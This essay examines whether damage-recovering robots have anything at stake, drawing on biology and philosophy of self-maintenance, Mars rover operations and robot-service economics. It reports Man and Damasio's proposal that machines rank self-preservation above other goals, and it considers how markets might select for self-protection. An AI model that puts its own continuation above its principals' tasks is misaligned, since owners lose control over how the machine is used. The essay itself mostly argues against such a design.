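A robot that loses part of a leg can work out how to limp without an internal model of its body, even though it looks as if it understands what happened to it. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson acknowledged in 2006 that robots could recover without such a model, but objected that this took too many physical tests. Cully and colleagues' robot has since recovered in a few trials by correcting a list of gait speeds, and Liu and colleagues' trained controller recovers without a separate model of the new body.

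Someone who sees a robot limp can't tell whether it has a revised model of its body. Recovery alone is not evidence of self-representation, let alone self-awareness.

Lipson could answer that a corrected list of gait speeds is itself a very simple self-model, since it predicts what the robot's movements will do. But the term would then cover a great deal, including any machine with a fault detector. In 2011 he described a model bridge whose vibration sensors could reveal weakened joints, and said that it had a self-image in a primitive sense, enough to turn on a red light when something was wrong.

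Performance on a new task is better evidence of a body model than performance on a practiced one. A robot arm described in 2019 used one model both to put balls in a cup and to write letters with a marker, without training for either task. A library of walking gaits can't be reused for different tasks in this way. If a damaged robot that had only ever walked could crawl at the first attempt, that would be good evidence that it had revised a model of its body, but not that it experienced having one.

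## Whether anything is at stake for a robot that recovers from damage

A bent robot arm is a problem for the people who need it to work. A broken leg is a problem for a wild animal even though nobody has given the animal a task, because an animal that can't feed or escape will soon die. Several philosophers and neuroscientists trace self-concern to the fact that living things have to keep themselves going, which makes some events good for them and others bad. They disagree about what else self-concern requires and whether a machine could have it.

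### What an organism must do to go on existing

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the classic version of the argument in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone lasts by keeping the same matter, whereas an organism exists only as long as it keeps replacing its matter through metabolism, though it doesn't depend on any particular atoms. Jonas concludes that an organism has to keep itself in existence from moment to moment and therefore has an interest in continuing. He ascribes some degree of inwardness, or a point of view, to even the simplest organisms.

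In the 1940s, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow ascribed purpose to devices that steer by feedback, such as a torpedo that homes in on a ship. Jonas replied that the torpedo carries out a purpose without having one of its own. It has sensors and motors, as an animal does, but it lacks the needs that make an animal use them. A robot that works out how to limp is far more capable than a torpedo, but Jonas's objection still applies because it concerns needs rather than capability.

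The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described self-maintenance more precisely as autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell's chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals concentrated enough to react. If either fails, so does the other. Evan Thompson combined this idea with Jonas's in *Mind in Life* (2007). On his account, a system that produces itself also creates a standard for judging events, since some help the production continue and others hinder it. Sugar, for example, is food only in relation to an organism that needs it, such as a bacterium. Thompson thought that conscious experience probably also required a nervous system, so he did not conclude that bacteria are conscious.

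Mossio and Bich (2014) state the condition in terms of organization: the effects of an organism's activity help determine whether the organism can exist. They add that a circular process qualifies only if its parts depend on one another and shape the processes that maintain them. The heart, for example, pumps blood through vessels, some of which supply the heart muscle. The water cycle doesn't qualify, because the mountains that direct the water would exist without it. This restriction matters for robots because every feedback controller forms a circle, in which sensor readings lead to commands, commands lead to movements, and movements change the readings. That circle doesn't produce or maintain the motors and sensors.

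Ezequiel Di Paolo found a gap in the theory of autopoiesis. A cell either produces itself or doesn't, so the theory separates fatal conditions from survivable ones, but it doesn't explain how one survivable condition can be worse than another from the cell's own standpoint. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), he added a requirement he called adaptivity. A system near the limit of what it can survive must distinguish changes that move it toward that limit from changes that move it away, and counteract the dangerous ones.

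A simple calculation illustrates the difference between adaptivity and an ordinary safety cutoff. If $m$ is the margin between the present state and the limit, and the margin is shrinking steadily, the time left is

$$T = \frac{m}{-\,dm/dt}$$

Suppose motors fail at 90 degrees Celsius. One motor is at 80 degrees and warming by 2 degrees a minute, so it has 5 minutes left. Another is at 85 degrees and cooling, so it is in no danger. A cutoff at 82 degrees would stop the second motor at once and leave the first running for another minute. An adaptive system would act on the first motor and leave the second alone.

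Thompson accepts the addition of adaptivity. *Enactive approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson, 2012) lists it among the ideas that extend the original theory of autopoiesis and perhaps even depart from it.

### Where feeling and consciousness come in

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio bases his account of feeling on homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body within the narrow range of conditions in which it can live. Hunger and pain inform an animal about this regulation. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes feelings as signals that something needs repair, which motivate a living thing to seek better conditions for survival. On this view, a system that feels must not only regulate its internal state but also represent that state in a way that lets the system experience it. Kingston Man and Damasio write that robots have no such representation, in a passage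 quoted in the blog post *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019).

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and challenges the assumption that computation is enough to produce it. He considers conscious AI unlikely if development continues on its present course, but more plausible as AI becomes more brain-like or life-like. He told Nautilus that consciousness is "very closely tied up with being alive" and added that he might be wrong.

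These views set different requirements. Jonas thinks metabolism is enough for an interest in survival and some inwardness. Thompson and Di Paolo also require adaptivity, and they can say that events matter to a bacterium without calling it conscious. Damasio holds that feelings require a representation of the body's condition. Seth thinks consciousness requires life, but this doesn't commit him to saying that every living thing is conscious.

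Man and Damasio want to build machines with an artificial equivalent of feeling. Seth is more doubtful that machines could be conscious, but he doesn't rule it out. According to the interpretation in the blog essay *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, he is open to consciousness in an AI system that is "in some relevant sense alive". His view would therefore support consciousness in a limping robot only if the robot were alive in that sense, which a limp alone doesn't show.

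### Three tests for a robot

Despite these differences, the views suggest three questions that one can ask about any machine:

1. Does the system's existence depend on its own activity?
2. Does its standard of success come from its own continuation?
3. Does it regulate itself as it nears breakdown?

The first question comes from Jonas and the theory of autopoiesis, the second mainly from Thompson, and the third from Di Paolo and Damasio. If a machine passed all three, it would be reasonable to attribute self-concern to it. This would not prove that the machine is conscious, since Damasio and Seth both require more for consciousness.

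A robot vacuum cleaner shows why one test is not enough. It returns to its charger when its battery runs low, so it passes a loose version of the third test. But if it gets stuck on the way and runs out of power, it is not damaged, and it can resume cleaning once someone carries it to the charger.

The table applies the tests to the main recovery methods, with a bacterium for comparison:

| System | Does its existence depend on its own activity? | What sets its standard of success? | Does it regulate itself near breakdown? |
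|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes; without metabolism it normally decays | Its own continuation | Yes; some species form spores when food runs short |
| Four-legged robot of 2006 | No | Researchers: distance traveled | No; it remodels its body after unexpected readings or an outside signal |
| Camera-taught arms | No | Researchers: matching the camera's view, reaching a target | No; the software retrains after the shape changes |
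| Trial-and-error search | No | Researchers: forward speed, or a ball in a bin | Mostly no; some versions avoid risky movements |
| Trained controllers | No | Engineers: a reward for following commands and staying upright | In part; they act to prevent falls |

All four methods fail the first test. A six-legged robot that loses a leg and never walks again will last at least as long as one that recovers, and probably longer, because walking wears out its motors. An animal, by contrast, can't preserve itself by stopping its metabolism.

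On the second test, people set the measure of success in every case. Cully and colleagues could use the same search algorithm for walking and for dropping a ball in a bin by changing the measure. When the legged robot flipped over, the trial scored zero, whether or not the flip had harmed the robot.

The trained controllers seem to come closer, because their reward often includes staying upright. Liu and colleagues even labeled one term "alive". In simplified form, such a reward is

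$$r = r_{\text{speed}} + b\,u$$

where $u$ is 1 while the robot is upright and 0 after it falls. If engineers gave $b$ a large negative value, the same training program would produce a controller that throws the robot to the ground as fast as possible. The robot would meet its new standard perfectly and go on existing. A bacterium that sought out whatever destroyed it would soon be gone.

The biological views require that a system's existence depend on meeting its standard, but not that the system choose that standard. A bacterium didn't choose its standard either, since natural selection shaped what it seeks and avoids. The existence of a robot designed by people could in principle also depend on meeting its standard, so being built in a factory does not rule out self-concern.

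Trained controllers do best on the third test. They respond to a stumble before it becomes a fall, and the one in *FT-WBC* takes weight off a leg with a faulty motor. But engineers chose falling as the limit, and a fall rarely destroys the machine, as the *Berkeley Humanoid* robot's record suggests. Similarly, Kim's penalty for uncertain gaits protects a score that Kim defined.

#### A standard without metabolism?

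Some philosophers define success by something other than survival. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama define it by how an agent's goals and its patterns of perceiving and moving depend on one another. The agent fails when these stop fitting together. Their main example is a mistake common in infants. A baby finds a toy several times at place A, then watches someone hide it at place B, and still reaches for A. This is an error because the baby's established way of reaching conflicts with its goal of getting the toy, even though nothing threatens the baby's life.

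If they are right, a robot might have standards of its own without having to keep itself alive. It would need goals and habits that support one another, however, and a behavior-performance map has none. Its 13,000 gaits are stored in separate cells, and the software can delete one without affecting the rest. A trained controller is a harder case because a single network produces all its movements, but its goal is still set from outside, as a commanded speed.

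### Simulated robots that keep their neurons in balance

In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo had already simulated robots that recover by regulating an internal condition. The robots had the simple task of moving toward a series of lights, and he then swapped their left and right sensors. According to *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010), the model is a minimal version of a 1962 psychological experiment in which a person adapted to a comparable disruption.

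The robots' artificial neurons keep their connections fixed as long as their activity stays within set bounds. When a neuron's activity leaves those bounds, its connections begin to change. A simplified version of the rule is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,p(z_j)\,z_i z_j$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the neurons' activities, and $\eta$ sets the speed of change. The factor $p$ is zero while neuron $j$ is within its bounds. If the bounds were 0.2 and 0.8, for example, an activity of 0.5 would leave the connections alone, and an activity of 0.95 would start to alter them.

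Di Paolo used an evolutionary algorithm to select robots for both approaching lights and keeping their neurons within bounds. When he swapped the sensors, the robots could no longer approach lights. The swap usually pushed neurons out of bounds too, which caused the connections to change. After a long period of poor performance, the robots approached lights again. They also eventually recovered from large changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

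Unlike in the other recovery methods, the robot never measures its success at the task. It has no residual, no library of gaits and no reward after the disruption. Its connections change because an internal condition is out of range, and they stop changing when the condition is back in range. Of the systems considered here, it comes closest to meeting the third test.

In Di Paolo's simulated robot, keeping neurons within bounds is linked to approaching lights only because Di Paolo selected for both. If the sensors were swapped and the neurons happened to stay within bounds, the learning rule would not change the robot, however far it drove from the light. A neuron could also stay out of bounds forever without harming the simulated body, because the bounds only trigger the learning rule. An animal's body temperature, by contrast, has a safe range because proteins and cells fail outside it.

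### Soft robots and materials that heal

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) describe robots that damage could really harm. They observe that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without specifying whose goals. They propose that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as a goal of its own and put it above its other goals, as organisms do. Such a machine would need a body that can be harmed and a way to sense its own condition. Science News reports that they expect soft robotics to supply the raw materials and deep learning to also play a role. A soft skin with sensors throughout could detect a cut or a pinch that a metal shell would hardly register.

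This research proposal identifies something that the recovery experiments lack. The soft wrist that Avtges and colleagues burned and cut partly fits the proposal, since its actuators are easy to damage and its software detects the effect. But the software corrected its force estimates so that the wrist could follow a surface. Without that task, the burn would have required no response.

Vulnerability also isn't enough to give a machine a stake in staying intact. A wine glass is highly vulnerable, and nobody thinks it has such a stake. A program could protect the glass very effectively without making breakage bad for the glass. Man and Damasio's goal of self-preservation would belong to the machine only if the machine's existence depended on pursuing it, which is the first test again.

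Self-healing materials can restore a robot's body, which no new gait can do. Some polymers contain chemical bonds that break when heated and form again as the material cools, so a cut can close if its edges touch. Other materials contain tiny capsules of liquid. A crack breaks the capsules, and the liquid flows into the gap and hardens. Heat also mends the metal struts in *VSL-Skin*.

When a robot's heat-healing polymer mends, the healing is a property of the material more than of the robot. A strip of the polymer on a laboratory bench will mend as well as one on a robot's arm if someone warms it. Living skin heals because its cells grow and divide, which requires blood from the rest of the body. A detached piece of skin soon dies unless it gets a new blood supply or someone preserves it. A robot would come closer to this if its body tore a little every day and it had to find the energy to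 heal the tears before they spread. Its activity would then maintain the body that made the activity possible, though engineers usually try to avoid building such machines.

### Robots that absorb parts from other robots

The robots that Wyder and colleagues assemble from magnetic bars go further toward replacing their own matter. The final version of their paper, published in *Science Advances* in July 2025, defines robot metabolism by two criteria. The robot must grow using only its own abilities, with no active physical help except from robots made of the same components. It may receive only energy and material from outside, and the material must be robots or robot parts.

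In the main experiment, six separate bars joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star, which combined into a flat shape with a tail. This shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself against an obstacle into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which increased its speed down a 10-degree slope by about two-thirds.

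Adding a module to one of these robots is closer to fitting a spare part than to digestion, which limits the comparison with biological metabolism. An organism breaks down food and builds its own parts from the pieces, whereas these robots take in finished modules that people have built, each with more than $200 worth of materials. The connectors also don't share electrical power, so a new module's battery can power its own motors but not those of the other modules.

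A person at a keyboard controlled every physical experiment, as in the replacement of a depleted module. Folding the tetrahedron was so difficult that the operator had to learn it over 37 attempts while the researchers adjusted the slope and the obstacle. After the last adjustment, the first success came on the sixth attempt. When one robot helped lift others into shape, three tetrahedrons formed in ten attempts with the final setup. The researchers also ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each in which the bars moved at random. The flat shape with a tail formed in 44.3 percent of them, and the tetrahedron never formed. The researchers argue that more runs would eventually produce one, so the bars could in principle "grow" without an operator. Such growth would happen by chance, so it would not be regulation.

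The researchers tested recovery from damage by letting structures fall from a 30-centimeter ledge. Some broke apart and reassembled, in one case after about four minutes of maneuvering. Several attempts failed, including some in which bars rolled down the ramp out of reach. The researchers kept the drop low to avoid breaking any bars, so the experiment tested only recovery from lost connections.

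#### Dead modules and the three tests

A bar detaches when its battery runs low, which comes close to meeting the first test. Wyder and colleagues compare this to apoptosis, the programmed death of cells in a larger organism. A structure would therefore fall apart unless it found new bars to replace the depleted ones.

That dependence comes from a rule in the software, though. Without that rule, the permanent magnets would hold the bars together with no power. The "dead" bars also stay intact and anyone can recharge them, whereas a dead cell breaks down for good. In the replacement experiment, the robot connected to a new bar before the old one ran its "death sequence", and the operator then steered it through the pickup. The exchange was planned, and the robot did not have to notice that it was in danger.

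Like the vacuum cleaner's rule, the low-battery rule passes only a loose version of the third test, because it acts at a fixed threshold. But it also helps protect the rest of the structure from a useless part, which the vacuum cleaner's rule does not do.

Wyder gives a clear answer on the second test in *Robots eating other robots*. Designers would give the robots a purpose, such as building a lunar colony, and survival would come first because a robot that doesn't survive on the Moon can't build anything there. Many small robots would explore and then combine into a crane or a building, which would absorb the remaining robots. In this plan, a small robot's survival is worth protecting until the colony needs its parts. Organisms sometimes sacrifice themselves too, as a bee does when it stings, but these robots' survival has value only because it serves a purpose that somebody else gave them.

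Wyder and colleagues write that robots will have to "physically care for themselves" because engineers can't maintain growing numbers of them. Columbia Engineering's announcement of the work quotes a similar remark that robots must learn to take care of themselves. In both statements, care means maintenance. A building can have automatic sprinklers without caring about fire, and a robot could likewise maintain itself well for its owner's benefit without caring whether it gets damaged.

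### Could learned self-protection play the same role?

Functionalists reject the demand for a living body. They define a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. Injury causes pain, for example, and pain causes an animal to guard the injured part, stop what it was doing and avoid the danger next time. If a robot learned to do all this, it would have a state with the same role. On this view, it would not matter whether the robot's body renewed itself by metabolism.

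Kleiner supports part of this reply in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, even though he considers biological naturalism indispensable for a balanced science of AI consciousness. He points out that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Those properties can't explain why only living things should be conscious if machines can have them. A defender of the biological view then has to name a property that matters for consciousness and that machines lack.

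The answer closest to Jonas's view is that protecting the robot's body isn't for the robot's sake if the robot loses nothing when it stops. A museum guard, however skillful, protects a painting for the sake of the museum and its visitors, because theft isn't bad for the painting itself. A robot's software may protect its body in the same way. Engineers can turn the robot off, store it for a year and turn it on again, or copy its software into another body, and it is hard to say what the robot would have lost.

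Functionalists can object that this assumes its conclusion, since the dispute is about whether anything is lost *to the robot*. A crushed robot ceases to exist, and so does a crushed bacterium. If that is a loss for the bacterium, proponents of the biological view have to explain why it isn't one for the robot. They answer that a bacterium consists of an activity that keeps itself going, whereas a robot is an object that sometimes performs activities.

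Some organisms can pause much as a robot can, which makes the distinction between them less clear. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can dry out until their metabolism almost stops and then revive in water. Clinics freeze human embryos and thaw them years later. Being able to pause a robot without harm therefore doesn't show that nothing is at stake for it. A defender of Jonas can reply that a tardigrade built and maintained its body before it dried out and must do so again afterwards, while a robot never maintained its body at all. This reply is reasonable, but it bases self-concern on how a system maintains itself over its lifetime. Being able to switch a robot off and on again would then no longer be evidence that it lacks self-concern.

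Even if the functionalist argument is sound, it gives little reason to think anything is at stake for the robots in these experiments. Protecting the body means doing the task somewhat less well, and most of the recovery methods reward only task performance. Cully and colleagues' search would select a fast gait that wears out the remaining legs over a slightly slower one that spares them. Zhang's search likewise allowed the body to stretch more if the robot travelled farther. An animal with a sore leg often stops walking and lies down until the leg is better. None of these robots would do that unless someone had included resting in its score.

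## Whether demand for fault tolerance leads to self-concern

The owner of a robot that must work alone for years might have good reason to reward it for resting a damaged leg. If enough owners paid for robots that monitor and protect their own bodies, engineers might build self-concern into them without intending to. Whether this is likely depends on how owners deal with damage now and what they pay for.

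### Damaged wheels on Mars

Nobody can travel to Mars to repair a rover, so a rover needs to look after itself more than most robots do. NASA's Spirit landed there in January 2004 for a 90-day mission. By that summer, its right front wheel needed up to two and a half times as much energy to turn, according to the NASA JPL feature *Designing New Ways to Drive on Mars*. Engineers heated the gear lubricant, which helped only a little. They then disabled the same wheel on a duplicate rover on Earth and ran hundreds of tests to learn how to drive on five wheels.

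A wheel that doesn't turn acts as a brake, so Spirit veered to the right. The engineers corrected this by turning the wheels to the left. They also had to tell the navigation software that the wheels were straight, because otherwise it would have straightened them. They drove the rover backward so that it dragged the bad wheel instead of pushing it into the soil. They could send commands only once a day, so they wrote the corrections as if-then rules that the rover could follow by itself. They estimated that the bad wheel would last another 200 to 1,700 meters, and saved it for climbing and precise positioning. This way of driving suited the damage, but people on Earth had devised it and decided how to ration the wheel.

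The motor on one of Spirit's wheels stopped in March 2006, with winter approaching. The rover had enough power for about an hour of driving a day on flat ground, and it had to reach a slope where its solar panels would face the sun (Berardelli, 2006, *Spirit Team Facing Critical Decision As Martian Winter Approaches*). When the dragging wheel made it too hard to climb through soft soil, the controllers turned the rover around and headed for another slope. "Assuring survival has to take priority over science," said Steve Squyres, the mission's principal investigator. Man and Damasio want machines to rank their goals in this order, but here the team did the ranking, and it did so because the science would have ended if the rover failed, not because of the rover's own interests.

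In late 2009, when Spirit was already stuck in sand, its right rear wheel began to stall. The cause might have been the terrain or the motor, and NASA JPL's *Another Stall of Right-Rear Wheel Ends Drive* (2009) reports that the engineers needed several days just to prepare tests to tell which. They had already spent months rehearsing an escape with spare rovers in California, but losing a second wheel made escape unlikely, according to Discover's *Future Looks Grim for Stuck Mars Rover*.

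That December the engineers tried the right front wheel again. NASA JPL's *Rotations by Spirit's Right-Front Wheel, Sol 2117* (2009) notes that the wheel turned, at first with apparently normal motion, although nobody had used it for driving since March 2006. Either the fault had changed or the original diagnosis was too pessimistic. A rover that tested its own bad wheel every few months might have regained some use of the wheel while it could still drive.

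Curiosity, which landed in 2012, has aluminum wheels with a skin only 0.75 millimeters thick. *Assessing Mars Curiosity Rover Wheel Damage* (Rankin, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team tracks the cracks. After every kilometer, the rover photographs its wheels in five positions, which takes two to two and a half hours. Team members check the pictures for new breaks, then spend one to two weeks measuring each crack in an image editor.

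The damage also led the team to give the rover less independence. Its navigation program can judge terrain farther ahead than human planners can check in advance, so the team restricted the program's use for about three and a half years. Meanwhile, planners changed the route to avoid sharp rocks.

One improvement runs on the rover itself. NASA JPL's *An Algorithm Helps Protect Mars Curiosity's Wheels* (2017) describes traction-control software that adjusts the speed of each wheel as it climbs a rock. In tests on Earth, it reduced the load on the leading wheels by 20 percent and on the middle wheels by 11 percent. One of Curiosity's wheels later traveled 9.2 km between its first and third broken treads, whereas tests had predicted 3.6 km. Rankin and colleagues credit both the software and the planners' avoidance of sharp rocks, but they rate avoiding the rocks as more effective.

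If all 19 treads on one wheel broke, the rover could tear off the loose part and drive on what remained. IEEE Spectrum's *If Necessary, Mars Rover Curiosity Could Rip Its Own Wheels Off* explains that this plan is meant to keep a loose wheel from damaging the cable to its motor. The engineers would decide whether to do it, and they intend to consider it once 14 treads have broken.

Photographs from March 2026 in PetaPixel's *There's an Even Larger Hole in the Wheel* (2026) show severe wheel damage on Curiosity, but the rover remains fully mobile after more than 32 km, according to *Here's what 6 years of driving on Mars did to the wheels* (Mathewson, 2026). Human care has worked well for Curiosity, but it takes a team of specialists for a single rover, and no company could afford that for a fleet of hundreds.

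### Spares, service contracts and safety stops

On Earth, owners of commercial robots can usually get a new part or a new robot. Boston Dynamics claims that replacing the limbs of Atlas, its humanoid factory robot, takes under five minutes. The company also offers a service plan for the four-legged Spot that covers accidental damage and promises a repaired or replacement robot within 10 business days. RobotLAB, a reseller, offers in its *Service & Support Plans* to ship a replacement within 72 hours. Skydio, a drone maker, sells cover that applies even when the owner can't recover the drone. In Japan, the company GMO has a "humanoid ambulance", a van with an engineer on board who repairs broken humanoid robots where they work (Ghoshal, 2026, *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids*).

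Many companies rent out robots instead of selling them. Formic, based in Chicago, rents out more than 250 industrial robots for a fixed monthly fee that includes repairs and replacements, according to The AZB's *Robot Rentals*. Antena 3's *BBC*, a Romanian account of a BBC story, reports that an engineer in a remote control room can take over a rented robot if necessary.

Renting gives the provider a direct interest in robots that keep working, because the provider pays for breakdowns. But the contracts specify hours of service, and the provider can supply those hours however it likes. Legal 500's *Robotics As A Service* (2026) gives 95 percent of scheduled hours as an example of a promised level, with credits or lower fees for the customer if the provider falls short. A robot that fails once every 500 operating hours and is then out of service for 8 hours is available 98.4 percent of the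 time. It could fail three times as often and still meet the target, even if it had no ability to recover from damage.

Commercial robots monitor their own condition to some extent. A connected Spot sends its manufacturer a record of its falls and detected faults, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, though some customers can turn this off. The record presumably helps the company service and improve its robots.

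A damaged robot working near people may have to stop even if it could carry on. Machinery safety rules generally require that a fault in the control system not create a danger, and stopping is the simplest way for an arm on a fixed base to comply. A movement that compensates for the damage could swing the arm through a space where workers have learned it is safe to stand.

The rules may become stricter for robots that adapt. From January 20, 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will cover machines with self-evolving behavior for the first time, as Popa reports in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain* (2026). Popa discusses robots that learn new tasks, but a controller that changes its gait after damage might also count as self-evolving. That would give manufacturers of factory robots another reason to have a damaged robot simply stop.

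Stopping is harder for a robot that has to balance. Boston Dynamics (2026) gives Atlas's weight as 90 kg, and the robot could fall on someone if its legs lost power. To stop safely, such a robot has to stay upright on damaged hardware long enough to kneel or sit. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to develop damage recovery even for robots that must stop after a fault, but the recovery only has to last a few seconds.

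### What customers pay for

Skild AI advertises damage recovery more prominently than most companies. It raised close to $1.4 billion in January 2026 at a valuation of more than $14 billion, according to The Robot Report's *Skild AI raises $1.4B to build 'omni-bodied' robot brain* (2026). The article repeats the company's claim that its software can adapt to lost limbs and jammed wheels. The company's revenue in 2025 was about $30 million.

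By September 2026, Skild AI reported a revenue run rate of $100 million, which projects recent revenue over a full year, so the company may not have earned that much. Popa adds that its software was running on hundreds of robots at more than 60 companies, up from eight companies earlier in the year. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, the run rate is over $100,000 a year per robot. Part of the revenue may therefore come from development or installation work, but the company hasn't published enough detail to tell.

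Skild AI's *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics*, the company's own account of these sales, is more informative about what customers want. They need robots that are reliable, fast enough to keep up with the people on the same production line, and able to cope when a supplier changes a component or a factory rearranges a workstation. Both changes happen outside the robot's body. The post mentions breakdowns only in a list of questions that a company must answer before deploying robots. One of these, "Who fixes it when it breaks?", implies that somebody will repair the robot.

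Skild AI's recovery demonstrations featured robots that walk or roll, but mobility accounts for only 10 percent of its revenue. A larger project is electronics assembly in Houston. The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* reports that the software is attractive there because it needs less engineering for each new process. Skild AI says it is also piloting kitchen robots with Mitsui and "working towards" a deployment at Sumitomo Wiring Systems. *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* (Crow, 2026) reports that the newest model's real-world rollout is due by 2027.

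NVIDIA's *Skild AI*, a marketing page from a company that both supplies and invests in Skild AI, repeats the claims about jammed wheels and broken legs. It also promotes the software's ability to work on robots that cost $4,000 to $15,000, compared with $250,000 or more for conventional systems. Cheap hardware is less precise, so customers may value software that compensates for imprecision more than software that adapts to damage. Owners also have less reason to keep a damaged robot walking when the robot costs less.

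Skild AI warns against judging robots by videos, since a clip of one success looks the same whether the robot succeeds 5 percent of the time or 99 percent. The warning also applies to the company's own videos of damaged robots.

Humanoid robots have attracted large orders but have not yet done much paid work. Agility Robotics reported $174,362 in revenue for the first half of 2026, with no robot sales, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Agility also has a $300 million order from a related party for 1,000 robots, due to ship in 2027. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids over four years, subject to successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Neither deal is evidence of what customers will ask for after a year of breakdowns.

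### When damage recovery is worth the money

An example with invented figures shows why a spare can be a better buy than damage recovery. A warehouse robot fails once every 500 hours. Each failure stops it for 8 hours, and an hour of lost work costs $50. Spread over the time the robot is working, failures cost

$$\frac{8 \times 50}{500} = 0.80$$

dollars per operating hour. Software that adapts to the damage and saves half of the lost time is therefore worth $0.40 an hour.

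Suppose 20 robots share one spare, which costs $2 an hour to keep, or $0.10 per robot. Swapping it in takes half an hour. The 20 robots together fail about once every 25 hours, and each repair takes 8 hours, so in roughly a quarter of failures the spare is already replacing another robot. The robot that just failed then has to wait for its own repair.

| | Average stoppage per failure | Lost work per operating hour | Spare per operating hour | Total |
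|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 hours | $0.80 | none | $0.80 |
| Adaptation | 4 hours | $0.40 | none | $0.40 plus software |
| Shared spare | 2.3 hours | $0.23 | $0.10 | $0.33 |
| Both | 1.2 hours | $0.12 | $0.10 | $0.22 plus software |

The spare wins even if the software is free. Once the company has a spare, adding adaptation is worth less than $0.12 an hour.

Adaptation could still be profitable for a manufacturer, because copying software costs almost nothing. It saves $0.40 per operating hour, or $1,600 per robot over a 4,000-hour year, so a program that cost $1 million to develop would pay for itself in a year on 625 robots. If customers already had shared spares, breaking even in a year would take more than 2,000 robots.

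The result also depends heavily on how long a replacement takes. With a wait of 10 business days, as in Spot's service plan, a robot that works one eight-hour shift a day loses 80 hours per failure. Adaptation that saves half of that time is worth $4 per operating hour. On an island where the next supply ship is 30 days away, a robot that works around the clock loses 720 hours, and the same software is worth $36 per operating hour. A shared spare on the mainland saves no time until the ship arrives. No spare or technician will reach a robot on Mars, so adaptation may be the only option there.

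The owner bears all these costs. Moving the robot from a warehouse to an island makes damage recovery 90 times as valuable to the owner without making the damage any worse for the robot.

### How the market could lead to self-concern

The argument for self-concern starts with robots on remote islands. If a robot has to wait for instructions after every fault, its owner loses days of work, so the owner will want it to detect damage and respond without help. The response often involves a choice. A robot with a worn wheel might cross rough ground or take a longer route, and one with a failing motor might finish its job or stop to let the motor cool. Engineers can't write a rule for every such case. They could instead have the software estimate how each action will affect the robot's body and use that estimate in every decision.

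A robot on a long mission needs a working body for every task, even as the tasks change. Protecting the body could therefore become the most stable goal in the robot's software, and one that often takes priority over the current task, as it did for Squyres's team. Such a robot would look much like an animal from the outside, because it would monitor itself, weigh damage against its work and sometimes put its own safety first.

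Lipson expects demand to push robots toward looking after themselves. The Engineer quotes him as saying in 2025 that robots "need to learn to take care of themselves" if they are "going to become ...". In the same article, Hu imagines a household robot that bends its arm on the furniture, adjusts its movements and keeps working without a repair. Lipson is talking about usefulness to people, so his remark is no reason to think that the robots would have an interest of their own in staying functional.

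Natural selection gave animals a stake in their own survival, without anyone intending it, because those that protected themselves left more offspring. Similarly, if customers keep buying the robots that last longest, manufacturers will keep copying the designs of those that protect themselves best. Something like self-concern might then develop without any engineer planning it.

An animal passes on its design only if it survives long enough to reproduce, whereas a robot's design spreads when customers buy more copies. A drone that is destroyed in a burning building after reporting where people are trapped may sell better than one that turns back at the door. Customers therefore select for self-protection only to the extent that they benefit from it.

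Breeders have selected sheepdogs for work for centuries, and the dogs still look after themselves, but they inherited this self-concern from wolves, and they need food whatever their breeders want. A robot has no such ancestors, so selection for usefulness would have to produce self-concern from nothing.

### Why buyers may prefer robots without it

An owner sometimes does best by sacrificing a robot. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot completes a dangerous job, $B$ the benefit if it does, $q$ the probability that the job destroys it, and $R$ the cost of losing it. The owner gains on average by sending the robot when

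$$p\,B > q\,R$$

Suppose a robot worth $15,000 has a 60 percent chance of closing a valve and preventing $500,000 of flood damage, and a 90 percent chance of being lost. The expected benefit is $300,000 and the expected loss is $13,500, so the owner should send it. A robot that ranked its own preservation above all other goals would refuse to go, and few customers would buy such a robot.

In this calculation, $R$ is the only reason to protect the robot. Where no replacement can arrive, $R$ includes all the work the robot could still have done, so software that followed this rule would guard the robot's body very carefully. The same software would let the robot destroy itself for a small gain on the last day of its mission, when $R$ has fallen to almost nothing. NASA treated the Cassini spacecraft similarly. Its engineers took care of it for 13 years in orbit around Saturn, then steered it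 into the planet in 2017 to avoid contaminating moons that might support life.

Copying skills between robots further reduces what is lost when a body is destroyed. Boston Dynamics writes that once Atlas learns a task, customers can easily deploy that skill across their whole fleet. If a press crushes one Atlas, its replacement can start with the same skills. The replacement might lack only what the old robot's software had recently learned about that robot's worn joints, which would be of no use in a new body.

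Owners also benefit from being able to switch a machine off. A farmer can leave a tractor in a shed all winter but has to keep feeding a horse. A robot that fell apart unless it kept maintaining itself would share the horse's main disadvantage. Warehouses that are busy before Christmas and quiet afterward would have no use for such a robot.

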